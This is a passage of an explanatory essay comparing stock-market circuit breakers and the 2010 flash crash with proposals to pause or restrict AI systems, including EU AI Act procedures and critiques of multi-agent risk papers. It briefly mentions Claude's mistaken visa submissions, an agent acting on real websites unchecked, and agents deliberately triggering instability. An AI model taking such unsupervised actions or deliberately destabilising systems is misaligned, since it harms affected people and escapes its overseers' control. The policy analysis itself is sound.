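A trading halt does little harm. When an exchange pauses trading in a share for five minutes, shareholders keep their shares and the company keeps operating. Exchanges can also cancel trades, as they did after the flash crash, because a trade is an entry in a set of accounts.

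*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) suggests a similar rule for AI, under which regulators could require systems in safety-critical areas to pause their interactions, or return to an earlier strategy, when their behavior crosses a set threshold. This could work well for agents that act on other computer systems. A program can detect when an agent suddenly sends thousands of forms or deletes files at an unusual rate, and a company can restore the files from a backup. Some of Claude's mistakes were reversible too, since the State Department never processed the visa applications.

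Many other AI harms cannot be paused or cancelled. No one can reverse a suicide, or reliably recall a fake sexual image that thousands of people have copied. A company can switch off a model on its own computers, but it cannot retrieve one whose weights the public has downloaded. Switching off a model may also do harm if a hospital depends on it.

Circuit breakers also need a trigger. A share has a single public price that changes from moment to moment, but no comparable number exists for a teenager's gradually increasing dependence on a chatbot. Because legislators had nothing better to measure, the three-hour reminders in the New York and California laws are in effect pauses triggered by a clock.

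The AI Office can restrict a product or withdraw it from the EU market, which is a slower version of a trading halt. It must first notify the national authority concerned. Companies can see the procedure in advance and challenge the decision in court. This process is a clear improvement on using export controls to remove a model, but it would be far too slow for an emergency lasting minutes.

Rules drafted in advance carry over more easily than pauses. The market access rule was ready before Knight failed and fit the failure well. In the EU, the Digital Omnibus began in November 2025 as a bill to reduce paperwork and postpone deadlines. The version lawmakers adopted in summer 2026 also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent. A general-purpose image tool falls under the ban if such results are foreseeable and reproducible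 and the tool lacks adequate safeguards. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, probably sooner than a separate law could have taken effect.

But a draft reflects its drafters' guess about what will go wrong next. The draft of Regulation SCI covered exchanges, but the firm that failed was a broker. SB 53 prepares for catastrophes, while the incidents so far have been smaller and stranger. Even a finished law may not be ready to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and late national preparations as reasons for postponing the EU's high-risk rules. In late July 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum could identify only eight member states that had notified the Commission of their contact points for the AI Act, three of them provisionally.

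### The flash crash as a warning about AI

AI researchers cite the flash crash as an example of what may happen when many automated agents react to one another. Hammond and colleagues introduce it as a case in which trading algorithms "entered into an unexpected feedback loop". In a separate case study, they attribute the day's surge in trading to high-frequency algorithms, but add that later research found these algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting brief imbalances.

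The short version is closer to the public story than the case study is. The loop in the official account involved one simple selling program and may not have been self-sustaining. Readers who remember only the phrase about algorithms in a loop will think the cause is better established than it is.

However, the report's two practical points from the crash do not depend on the disputed question of who started the selling. The first is that competition pushes firms to use agents that act faster than their human supervisors can. The second is that pauses can help, and the five-second halt in the E-mini is good evidence for this.

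*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses the same case study and suggests that AI agents would have "even more flexible means of exploiting such situations" and might trigger instability on purpose. That may be true, but the 2010 crash offers little support for it. The fast traders were doing roughly what they did every day, and Sarao had switched off his program before the steepest part of the fall.

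Other market failures fit some concerns about AI better. Hammond and colleagues worry that a few similar models may end up running a vast number of agents, which could then all make the same move at once. That is much closer to February 2018, when the issuers of opposite bets on volatility all had to buy the same futures within minutes. Knight Capital is the obvious comparison for a company whose agent keeps acting on real websites while nobody reads the warnings.
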